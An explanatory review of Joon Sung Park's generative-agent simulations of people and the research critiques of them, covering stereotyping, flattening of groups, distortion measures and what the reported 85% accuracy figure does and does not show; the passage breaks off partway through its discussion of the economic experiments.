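# Criticisms of simulating people with language models, and how they apply to Joon Sung Park's work

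## What did Park and his coauthors build, and what did they claim for it?

A generative agent is a program that uses a language model and a description or memory of a person to answer or act as that person might. A language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent is a simulated participant when researchers use its answers in place of a human's in a study. Researchers hope to use these agents to pilot surveys cheaply, estimate how people would react to an event before any data exist, and try out policies and products in advance.

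The most common way to simulate a participant is demographic prompting. The researcher tells the model a person's age, race, gender, politics and similar facts, and asks it to answer as that person. More detailed methods add a life story, past survey answers or an interview.

Joon Sung Park introduced the term "generative agents" as a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. He belonged to the groups for human-computer interaction and natural language processing there, according to Stanford University's profile page, *Joon Sung Park*. He now runs Simile, a company that grew out of the research, according to RAISE Summit's conference speaker biography, also titled *Joon Sung Park*. Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang of Stanford, and Meredith Ringel Morris and Carrie Cai of Google, are his coauthors on all three projects described here. The projects simulated invented forum users, then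 invented townspeople, then real Americans, and the claims became more ambitious along the way.

### Social Simulacra: a crowd for an empty forum

People who design online communities tend to discover trolls, off-topic posts and quarrels over the rules only after many people have joined. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimReddit, a tool for exploring beforehand how a community might behave. It simulates a subreddit, a topic forum on Reddit. The designer writes down the community's goal, its rules and about ten short personas ("a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer"). GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, expands these into a thousand personas and writes posts in their names. Before each further reply, the program makes a weighted random choice about whether to continue the thread, and about half the time it brings in a new persona. The designer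 can add a troll or a moderator to a conversation, or rerun the whole simulation to see how differently the community might turn out.

To test realism, Park and colleagues took 50 subreddits created after GPT-3's release, so that the model could not repeat posts from its training data. They generated new conversations from each forum's goal and rules, then showed people one real and one generated conversation and asked which was real. People chose wrongly in 41% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. When paid crowdworkers wrote the fake conversations, the error rate was 32%. In a separate study, 16 designers used the tool for communities of their own, and all but one revised their design after reading the first batch of posts.

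So the text could often pass for real forum discussion. Park and colleagues did not claim that the forums would really have developed that way. They wrote that no model, however powerful, would let the technique predict how a social system will develop. SimReddit could accept a persona's race and gender, but they left both out of the interface because research on personas recommends describing behaviour instead, to avoid stereotyping. They also warned that the tool "cannot and should not replace actual participatory engagement with users."

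### Generative Agents: twenty-five characters with a past

SimReddit's users had a one-line description and no history. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built characters that accumulate one. They put 25 of them in Smallville, a small town in the style of the video game *The Sims*, and wrote a paragraph about each. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, lives with his wife and son, and thinks well of the old couple next door. ChatGPT generated what the characters did and said. (Verbs like "plan" and "remember" are a convenience here; Park and colleagues add a footnote that they do not mean to suggest human-like agency.)

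The main technical contribution is the memory stream, a running list in plain English of everything a character has done or observed. The list soon outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the program scores every entry and passes on only the highest:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each term to between 0 and 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. The language model rates the importance of each new entry from 1 to 10; tidying a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance is how similar the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The program computes it as the cosine similarity of numerical representations of the two texts.

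Reflection and planning also add entries to the same list. Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The program gives the model the latest 100 entries and asks what general questions they could answer. It then retrieves the memories relevant to those questions and stores the model's conclusions, such as that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. For planning, the model outlines a day in five to eight chunks, then splits these into hours, and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 p.m.

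Park and colleagues evaluated the characters by believability. They interviewed the characters, and 100 evaluators, who had each watched a replay of a character's life, ranked the answers from five conditions. On a rating scale that generalises the one for chess players, the full system scored 29.89. A version without memory, reflection or planning scored 21.21, and crowdworkers who role-played the characters scored 22.95, though Park and colleagues cautioned that the crowdworkers did not represent the best human performance. The characters also showed some group behaviour. Over two game days, word of a Valentine's Day party spread from one character, Isabella, to twelve others, and five of them turned up.

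The characters were invented, so nobody could check whether an agent matched a real person, but some errors were still clear. One character said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. Isabella accepted nearly every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and eventually professed a keen interest in literature that was not in her description. Park and his colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the training that makes chatbots helpful and polite. In both cases something in the underlying model overrode the character, and much of the later criticism concerns the same problem in imitations of real people. The researchers themselves thought that agents might exhibit stereotypes and might do worse at imitating marginalised groups, about whom the models have less data. They thought a fundamental remedy would have to come from better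 language models, and they argued that designers should use agents to complement human stakeholders, not replace them.

### Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People

Game companies took an immediate interest in Smallville, but Park was more interested in social science. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he proposed using agents to study how people in an online forum might respond to a measure against disinformation. Believable characters aren't enough for that. "If you're designing a new policy, you want your simulations to be accurate," he said in HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025). The team now wanted to build a population of agents on which researchers could try out policy proposals, so it needed real people for the agents to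 imitate and be checked against.

The resulting study appeared in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Park and his coauthors have since revised it with newer models and new measures, and the current version is titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The well-known 85% figure comes from the November 2024 version.

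A recruitment firm found the participants, and the team stratified the sample by age, race, gender, region, education and political ideology to resemble the US adult population. The final sample had 1,052 people. Each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, a program that asked questions aloud, transcribed the replies, and decided after each one whether to follow up or move on. The team shortened a script from the American Voices Project, which interviews a representative sample of Americans at length about their lives and views. The script opens by asking for the person's life story and later turns to subjects such as race in the United States. Park and his colleagues wanted a script written by outsiders so that they could not, even unintentionally, fit the interview to the later tests. On average, the program added 82 follow-up questions to the 99 scripted ones, and participants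 spoke about 6,500 words.

Participants then took four sets of tests:

- the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, from which the study used 177 questions with fixed answer options;
- a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism);
- five economic games with real money, such as deciding how to split $5 with another participant;
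- five published experiments, in which chance decided who saw which version of a scenario.

Two weeks later they took the same tests again, without a second interview.

The agents are simpler than the ones in Smallville. For each question, the program puts the person's whole interview transcript into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it doesn't have to select a few memories. It also adds notes on the transcript that the same model wrote beforehand in the role of a psychologist, behavioural economist, political scientist or demographer, depending on the question. The prompt never includes the person's own answers to the tests. It has the model describe the kind of person who would choose each answer, consider why this participant might choose it, weigh the options and predict a response. The procedure therefore starts from types of people, even when it has 6,500 words from the individual.

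### What "85%" means

People do not answer a survey the same way twice. After two weeks the participants repeated, on average, 81.25% of their GSS answers. The agents matched 68.85% of the original answers, where random guessing would match about 27%. Park and colleagues combined the two figures into a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

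A score of 1 would mean the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them. The division makes sense because it would be odd to fault an agent for missing an answer the person would have changed anyway.

The 85% figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency when they retook the survey, so it doesn't mean that the agents got 85% of the answers right. An average agent got about 122 of the 177 questions right, while the participants repeated their own answers on about 144. The ratio doesn't show how high either number is. An agent that matched 51% of the answers of people who repeated only 60% of theirs would also score 0.85. Random guessing scores about 0.33 rather than zero. Stanford HAI described the result correctly in the body of its article, saying that the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own.

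The interviews' contribution is clearer from a comparison with two simpler kinds of agent that the team built for each participant. The demographic agent's prompt stated only the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age (for example, a conservative, a strong Republican, white, male, 50 years old). The persona agent's prompt was a short paragraph that the participant had written as if to a stranger. The demographic agents reached a normalised accuracy of 0.71 and the persona agents 0.70. A normalised accuracy of 0.71 corresponds to a raw accuracy of roughly 58%, or about 102 of 177 questions. The two-hour interview therefore added about 20 correct answers per person, which is a real gain, but the model could reach most of the headline accuracy with only five demographic facts.

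Park and colleagues used a random subset of 100 agents to test where the gain comes from. When they reduced each transcript to a bullet-point summary of facts, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.83, so the agents relied mainly on what people said and much less on how they phrased it. With 80% of the interview removed at random, the score was still 0.79. Agents given the person's other survey, personality and game answers instead of the interview scored 0.76, which the team took as a sign that interviews contain information surveys miss. In the November 2026 revision, however, agents based on surveys and agents based on interviews perform about equally well.

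The score on the Big Five traits was 0.80, based on correlations instead of percentages. The agents' predictions correlated with participants' trait scores at 0.78, and participants' own two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. (Dividing 0.78 by 0.95 gives 0.82. The study computes its measures for each person before averaging, which probably explains the difference.) The score on the economic games was lower, at 0.66. In the experiments, the agents and the human participants each reproduced four of the five published effects.

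### The dangers the authors named

In the 2024 paper, Park and colleagues presented interviews partly as a way to avoid flattening agents into demographic stereotypes, and they cited work that had documented the problem or warned of it. This included *Large language models cannot replace human participants because they cannot portray identity groups*, by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson. They also cited Myra Cheng and colleagues on caricature in simulations, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues on whose opinions language models reflect, and Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett on the illusions of understanding that AI can create in science. They compared the agents' accuracy across political, racial and gender groups and found an improvement. Park told Stanford HAI that this was because an interview contains a person's idiosyncrasies, so the model falls back on generalisations about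 race less often.

Critics of simulated participants raise three objections that apply to this work. First, a model may portray a group as outsiders imagine it, or with less variety than its members have, and an average accuracy score can hide both problems. Second, an agent that matches 69% of someone's survey answers may mostly reflect how Americans tend to answer, rather than capture that person. Third, critics fear that institutions will consult the real public less if they have a simulated one. Park and his coauthors wrote in 2022 that simulations should not replace engagement with real users, and by 2025 he expected agents to "power a lot of future policymaking and science."

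## Do the agents flatten groups and repeat stereotypes?

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, whose work Park and his coauthors cited in 2024, argue that the way language models learn leads them to misrepresent social groups. They mainly criticise demographic prompting. They describe two failures, misportrayal and flattening, and a further harm, essentialising, which can occur even when a researcher only wants a wide range of answers.

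Misportrayal means representing a group as outsiders imagine it instead of as its members describe themselves. People writing online rarely mention which groups they belong to. A blind woman who complains online about her landlord probably won't mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn from her post how blind people talk about landlords. Its training data does include text that describes blind people explicitly, much of it by sighted writers, and a prompt to speak as a blind person steers the model towards that text.

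Flattening means showing less variety within a group than really exists. Wang and her coauthors attribute it to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours a group's most common answer over rarer ones. This explanation is uncertain, because a model does best on this training when its probabilities match real frequencies, and sampling from such a model would give varied answers. But the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant seems to narrow its answers.

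Essentialising means treating an identity as a fixed trait that explains what a person thinks. If a prompt contains only an identity, the model has little else to base its answer on. GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when writing as a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when writing as a White man.

To test for misportrayal and flattening, Wang and her coauthors ran studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants wrote as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The questions ranged from what it is like to have that identity in America to healthcare and gun regulation. The researchers then collected 100 answers per question and identity from each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models.

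The evidence for flattening was strong. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity, on nearly all of the four measures. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three points. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. They missed complications that real respondents raised, such as using both he/him and they/them, or misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary. One of the open models hadn't been trained to moralise or refuse, but it also gave less varied answers than people, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation.

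The evidence for misportrayal was more mixed. For some identities, the models' text was closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own accounts. But in many cases the imitations and the members' accounts did not differ significantly, so it matters less which of them a model's text resembles.

Giving the model a name such as "Imani Pierre" instead of the label "a Black woman" usually brought its text closer to what members of the group wrote, though less so for White names. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not solve flattening. At the highest setting, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its responses were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures. When the aim was only a wide range of responses, specifying race or gender was unnecessary for every model, and random personas usually worked best. Wang and her coauthors also listed interview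 transcripts among the alternatives to identity labels, citing Park's study.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, they wrote that models are "doomed to" misportray and flatten groups. They later changed this to "likely to", which fits the evidence better.

### Identity as an explanation of everything

In 2023, Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang proposed a way to measure a related fault, caricature. They asked whether a simulated person's text is distinguishable from the model's default answer, and whether it exaggerates features associated with the person's identity at the expense of the topic.

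*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measures how much models exaggerate differences between groups in survey answers. The researchers gave four models the demographics of real respondents to the GSS and of World Values Survey respondents from 63 countries. Their stereotyping index compares how much of the variation in answers a demographic fact explains in real people's answers and in the models' answers. Politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The largest models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest. On the US questions, a team using the models to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong group half the time.

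Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, but the two can go together:

share explained by group = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

If the variation between political groups is 1.5 and the variation within them is 98.5, politics explains 1.5% of the total. If the members of each group then become more alike while the group averages stay the same, that share rises, reaching 67% when the variation within groups has fallen to about 0.75. A model can therefore make politics look decisive just by removing disagreement among people who share a political label. It may also push the group averages apart, and the index alone doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

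Models can also be biased in how they rate groups, not only in how they speak for them. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 combinations of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. That is a good reason not to use those models in place of human raters in research on stereotypes, but it is weaker evidence about an agent given a two-hour interview with the person it simulates.

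Chen and colleagues draw conclusions only about demographic prompting, not richer personas. The findings so far therefore apply directly to the demographic agents Park's team built for comparison, but only by analogy to the interview-based agents.

### Equal accuracy is not variety

Park replied in 2024 that interviews make the agents' accuracy more equal across groups because interviews are full of personal detail. He and his colleagues measured this with the demographic parity difference, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups. On the GSS, the gap between ideological groups fell from 12.35 percentage points with demographic agents to 7.85 with interview-based agents. The gap between racial groups fell from 3.33 to 2.08, and the gap between men and women was small for both kinds of agent.

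This answers the worry that agents might be much less accurate for some groups than for others, but it doesn't test whether they flatten groups. Suppose 70% of one group answer yes to a question and 70% of another group of equal size answer no. If every agent gives its group's most common answer, the agents are right 70% of the time in both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero, even though no agent gives the minority answer. Group membership explains 16% of the variation in the real people's answers and all of the variation in the agents' answers.

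The result for race did not hold with a newer model either. For the November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt the agents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The racial gap on the GSS was now 1.8 points for demographic agents and 3.6 for interview-based agents, so the interviews widened it. The ideological gap was 7.9 points for demographic agents and 6.9 for interview-based agents, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding each participant's other survey answers to the interview clearly reduced the ideological gap, to 5.2 points.

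Interview-based agents were more accurate than demographic agents for every racial group, even though the gap between groups was wider. They matched 69.4% of answers overall and the gap was 3.6 points, so they matched at least about 66% for the worst-predicted group. No racial group could have exceeded about 62% with demographic agents. Participants' own consistency over two weeks also differed by 3.7 points between racial groups, and people who change their answers more are harder to predict.

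### Eight distortions

The revision also contains a much more direct reply. Park and colleagues treated the agents as a sample of the public and measured eight ways in which that sample differs from the real one. They compared demographic agents with agents that had both the interview and the person's other survey answers. They also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it further on participants' real answers. For each distortion, they calculated how much of the gap between the demographic agents and people the richer method closed. For example, the demographic agents' answers had 0.70 of the spread of people's answers, and the interview-and-survey agents' had 0.87. This reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.13, or by 57%.

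| Distortion, and what it measures | Demographic agents | Interview-and-survey agents | Fine-tuned model | People | Gap closed by interviews and surveys | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean bias: distance of the average answer from people's, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 | 50% | 64% |
| Variance compression: spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 | 57% | 67% |
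| Distributional distance: how many answer options, on average, the answers would have to move to match people's distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 | 49% | 62% |
| Over-constraint: how strongly the answer to one question goes with the answer to another | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 60% | 71% |
| Dimensionality collapse: share of all variation that lies along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 64% | 77% |
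| Ideological sorting: how closely attitudes follow left-right ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 60% | 76% |
| Effect-size inflation: size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 46% | 100% |
| Hyper-rationality: excess of money-maximising choices in the economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 | −4% | −7% |

The median reduction was 53.5% for interviews plus surveys and about 69% for the fine-tuned model. Interviews alone reduced the gap by 37% to 50% on the six measures that use the GSS.

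The fine-tuned model did better, but it learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, so a researcher would need real answers before simulating any. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a version that saw only demographics. It closed just 2% to 11% of the gap on the first three measures in the table, so knowing more about each person mattered a great deal, even with training on real answers.

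Neither method reduced hyper-rationality. On average, the interview-and-survey agents contributed 56% of their money to a shared pot, while people contributed 74%. A model with no information about anyone contributed 50%, so the agents seem to have stayed near the model's default, whoever they were imitating. The hyper-rationality measure counts only errors in the selfish direction, so it leaves out an improvement in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. In that game, 98% of demographic agents cooperated, compared with 70% of the interview-and-survey agents and 64% of people.

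How much the richer data help with variety also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the model from the 2024 study, demographic agents had 0.94 of people's spread and interview-and-survey agents had 0.91, so the extra information did not reduce compression. With Opus 5.5, the agents were more accurate but less varied, and the demographic agents lost the most variety. The prompts also changed between the two analyses, so the model may not be the only cause. GPT-4o's answers also change more from one run to the next, so some of its variety was probably noise. Still, the result fits the warning by Wang and her coauthors that newer models would not easily fix flattening.

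Park's side has a good defence on variety, because any method that gives its single best guess for each person will rarely pick the unusual answer, and so will produce less variety than exists. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on participants' survey answers and demographics, and its predictions had 0.85 times the spread of people's answers, about the same as the 0.87 for the interview-and-survey agents. Much of the remaining loss of variety may therefore come from asking for a best guess. When the team asked the agents for probabilities instead, these were close to the real frequencies, so drawing answers at random from them might restore some of the variety on single questions. The defence is weaker for the links between answers to different questions, which were 1.74 times as strong in the agents as in people, and 1.45 times as strong in the statistical model.

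### Does the agent follow the person or the group?

The revision also tests for stereotyping. For each participant, Park and colleagues checked whether the agent agreed more with that person's real answers or with the answers of the matching demographic agent. Interview-based agents leaned slightly towards the stereotype, matching the demographic agent on 72% of questions and the person on 69%. With survey answers added, agents matched the demographic agent on 69% and the person on 73%. When these agents departed from the demographic answer, they were right 64% of the time, so most of their departures reflected something real about the person. But even the best agents were more typical of their groups than the participants were, who agreed with their demographic agents only 60% of the time when they answered again two weeks later.

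The agents also produced group differences that the human data don't show. Park's team divided participants in six ways, such as by race, gender and party, and tested whether the subgroups responded differently to the five experiments. Among people, 2 of the 30 comparisons showed a reliable difference, about what chance would produce. Interview-and-survey agents and demographic agents each showed 12. For 11 of the interview-and-survey agents' 12, the human data showed no reliable difference. The differences were 5.5 times the size of people's for demographic agents and 2.1 times for interview-and-survey agents. Park and colleagues note that some may be real differences that a sample of 1,052 people is too small to detect. Even so, a researcher who wants to know whether a policy message works differently on Black and White Americans has little reason to trust the agents' answer.

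The eight distortion measures leave part of the original objection untested because they describe the sample as a whole. In the example of the two groups that split 70 to 30 in opposite directions, the people divide evenly between yes and no overall, and so do the agents. The agents match the people's average and spread, and the accuracy gap is zero, even though all the agents within each group give the same answer. The measure of ideological sorting would reveal this problem if the groups were political, and on that measure the agents are still well above people, at 0.38 against 0.26. None of the eight measures would reveal it for race, gender or disability, the identities that most concerned Wang and her coauthors.

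Misportrayal is even harder to judge from these results. Wang and her coauthors compared paragraphs people wrote about their own lives, while Park's team scored choices from fixed lists. An agent might pick the same option as a Black participant on a question about policing but, if asked why, give reasons she would never give.

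## Does the 85% figure show that an agent captures a particular person?

Park and his colleagues judged the characters in Smallville, their simulated town from 2023, by how believable they were. That standard suits characters in a game, but it doesn't show that an agent is accurate. The issue is construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what its users say it captures.

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) applies this argument to the whole field that developed after Smallville. It reviews studies that put language models into agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals so that researchers can look for patterns in the group. In older agent-based models, the individuals followed simple rules. Social scientists distrusted these models, partly because modellers often chose the rules by intuition and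 didn't check the results against data. Language models make the individuals look far more lifelike, but that isn't evidence that they behave as real people do. Larooij and Törnberg found that studies often relied on face validity, meaning that the results look right to whoever inspects them.

They also think language models may make validation harder, because it is nearly impossible to work out why a model gave a particular answer. The models are also trained on the social science literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions may instead repeat a published finding.

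The 2024 study largely addressed this criticism. Park and colleagues compared each agent's responses on established surveys and experiments with those of the real person it simulated, so a plausible response still lowered the agent's score if it differed from the person's. But the 85% figure doesn't separate knowledge of the person from knowledge of how people in general answer.

### Scoring well without knowing the person

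Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a way to separate the two. They split each answer to a survey question, or item, into two parts:

answer = item mean + personal deviation

The item mean is the average human answer to a question. Suppose three people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 and answer 90, 70 and 50. The item mean is 70, and their deviations from it are +20, 0 and −20. A program that predicts 70 for everyone is wrong by about 13 points on average, so it scores about 87 out of 100 without using information about any individual. Another program predicts 60, 40 and 20. It gets every difference between the three people right, but each prediction is 30 points too low, so it scores only 70. Only the second program has individual fidelity, which means that its predictions track how each person differs from the average, yet the first gets the higher score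 on the usual kind of accuracy measure.

Ahn and colleagues applied this to four public datasets and to the models that earlier studies had built for those datasets. They compared each model with a baseline that predicts each participant's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. They also calculated how much of the variance in personal deviations each model explained, using the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations.

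| Dataset | Model's accuracy (0–100) | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twin-2K-500: over 500 questions put to 2,058 people | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Megastudy: new studies with people from the same pool | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| ANES: a political survey from the 2016 US election | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210: 210 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

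The baseline, which predicts the average for everyone, was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. Accuracy is defined differently in some of the datasets, so the scores are comparable only within a row. On Twin-2K-500, the model reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, a figure similar to Park's 85%, while the baseline reached 92.6%.

The models picked up something about individuals, but far less than they could have. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the Megastudy predictions between participants, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions again about four weeks later, which lets researchers separate stable differences between people from noise. Stable differences accounted for 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and the model explained about a tenth of what a perfect predictor could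 have.

Most of that stable variance is specific to particular questions. Only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points came from some people giving generally higher answers than others. The other 54.8 came from differences between people that varied from question to question. The model recovered about 10% of this part, while the person's own earlier answer to the question recovered 58%.

Richer personas helped only a little. In the Megastudy, the model explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no description of the person, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a description helps only when it is relevant to the question. On ten Twin-2K-500 items about support for policies, the model recovered question-specific differences that accounted for 13.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 items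 about other topics. Ahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the descriptions lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

This is the best objection to reading 85% as evidence that an agent captures a particular person, but it has limits. None of the four datasets includes the 1,052 people in Park's study, and none of the models was given a two-hour interview. The closest link to Park's work is SocSci210, which comes from a paper he and Bernstein wrote with Akaash Kolluri and Shengguang Wu. Its model had the lowest score of the four.

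The baseline also requires other people's answers to the same question, which a researcher trying out a new question doesn't have. A model that can estimate the average answer is useful then, and in the Megastudy the models' averages correlated with the real ones at 0.77. But estimating a population's average answer doesn't show that an agent captures a particular person.

### How the accuracy claims changed

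In 2024, interviews seemed to be far more informative than surveys, with a normalised accuracy of 0.85 against 0.76. In the April 2026 revision of the paper, interview-based agents reached 83% of participants' own consistency and survey-based agents 82%. Agents with both sources reached 86%, and demographic agents 74%. For the November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 and put raw accuracy first:

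| What the prediction used | GSS answers matched | Gap closed between demographics and retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | – |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 46% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 65% |
| Both, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 77% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

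The last column treats demographic agents as the starting point and people's own consistency as the goal. For interviews:

(69.4 − 60.4) ÷ (79.5 − 60.4) = 9.0 ÷ 19.1 ≈ 47%

So the interview closes just under half of the gap between demographic agents and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together close about two thirds. On the 150 scored questions, demographic agents got about 91 right and interview-based agents 104, while people repeated 119 of their own answers. An agent could score higher than people's own consistency, because when someone's answers waver, a perfect guess at their usual answer would match more often than two of their answers match each other.

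The first row of the table is the closest thing in Park's data to Ahn and colleagues' baseline. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would produce a normalised accuracy of about 0.75 (59.3 ÷ 79.5), so most of a figure like 85% can be reached without knowing anything about the person. Demographic agents barely improve on this. Interview-based agents, however, beat it by 10 points, whereas every model that Ahn and colleagues tested did worse than their baseline. On this evidence, the interviews give the model some information about individuals.

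Figures from different versions of the paper are not directly comparable. The interview-based agents' raw accuracy was 68.85% in 2024 and 69.4% in November 2026, but the later test left out 27 of the original 177 questions. The team removed them because they nearly repeated a question from the interview, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year. On the remaining 150, GPT-4o matched 65.6% of participants' answers, so the new model's score was almost 4 points higher. The versions also differ in whether they score agents against participants' first or second set of answers.

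The tie between interviews and surveys also depends on how the test was set up. A survey-based agent is not given the answer it has to predict, but it can use answers to closely related questions. For example, when it predicts whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, it has the person's view on sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the survey gives the agent more questions similar to the one being predicted than the interview does. When they scored the same predictions against participants' second set of answers, interview-based agents led by 0.85 points. The 2024 claim that interviews contain information surveys miss still has some support, since adding an interview to the survey answers raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

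Park and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. With answers from about 840 people, it reached 72.6%, level with the agents that had both sources. With 200 people, it reached 69.8%, about level with the interview-based agents. The best argument for the agents is that they did as well without seeing anyone's answer to the question. But a researcher who can already survey a few hundred people on that question gains much less from the agents.

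### Telling people apart

Ahn and colleagues criticised Park's 2024 study for comparing agents with people on their answers and not on their deviations from the average. The November revision includes a measure much closer to what they wanted. For each question, it correlates the agents' answers with the participants' answers across people. Knowing the average answer doesn't raise this correlation, which rises only if the agents give higher answers for the people who gave higher ones.

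On GSS questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" to "disagree", the interview-based agents' answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.57, while participants' own two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. On yes/no questions the figures were 0.65 and 0.88. The percentages in Ahn and colleagues' table correspond to lower correlations, roughly 0.13 to 0.33. Part of the difference between the studies is due to method, because Park's team estimated the correlation between the attitudes assumed to lie behind the answers, which gives higher values than correlating the answers themselves. Method probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many GSS questions are about politics and social issues, where Ahn and colleagues also found that models did best, and several minutes of the interview script are about a person's political views.

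The personality result looks weaker on the same measure. The correlation of 0.78 reported in 2024 compares the five trait scores within one person, so an agent scores higher if it rates itself as more agreeable than neurotic, as people tend to do. With Opus 5.5, this within-person correlation was 0.83 for interview-based agents and 0.73 for demographic ones. The correlation across people, which reflects individual differences, was 0.56 for interview-based agents and 0.86 for participants' own retest.

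An interview seems to help most on questions about subjects it covers. For the April revision, the team ranked GSS questions by how often a transcript gave enough evidence to infer the answer. After they dropped the 100 top-ranked questions, the interview-based agents' normalised accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.77, while the demographic agents' stayed at about 0.70. The interview's advantage roughly halved, which fits Ahn and colleagues' explanation that a description helps mainly with the subjects it covers.

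When the interview doesn't cover a subject, the agent's answer is a guess. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a reporter who had sat for the interview questioned the resulting agent. It correctly answered that the family had dogs when the reporter was growing up, apparently because the reporter had described a Colorado childhood full of camping trips. Asked for an embarrassing memory, it produced a false story about falling onto a table of snacks at a college party. The article also misreported the 85% figure as meaning that people's and agents' answers were "85 percent identical." Michael Bernstein was more modest about the team's work, telling the magazine that a two-hour interview doesn't capture a person "in anything near your entirety" but seems to be enough for a sense of someone's attitudes.

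### Predicting behaviour

The evidence is weaker for what people do than for what they think. In one of the five economic games, a participant chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. In 2024, interview-based, persona and demographic agents did not differ significantly in their average error when predicting such choices. The 0.66 score for the games came from a correlation across one person's five choices. Park and colleagues now note that this measure largely rewards knowing which games draw larger amounts.

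The newer model did not help. Before collecting the data, the team registered a prediction that interview-based agents would beat demographic and persona agents. In the November analysis, this held for the GSS and, on average, for the Big Five, but not for the games. In the games, the interview-based agents' average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.285, compared with 0.274 for demographic agents and 0.275 for persona agents. Within each game, the correlation across people between the interview-based agents' choices and participants' choices averaged 0.11, compared with 0.04 for demographic agents. Participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44, so people are fairly inconsistent in these games, but the agents still miss most of the consistent differences between them.

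The five experiments instead test whether a group of agents responds to a change in a scenario as a group of people does, so even a perfect result would not show that any one agent captures its person. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by the typical spread of answers within them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

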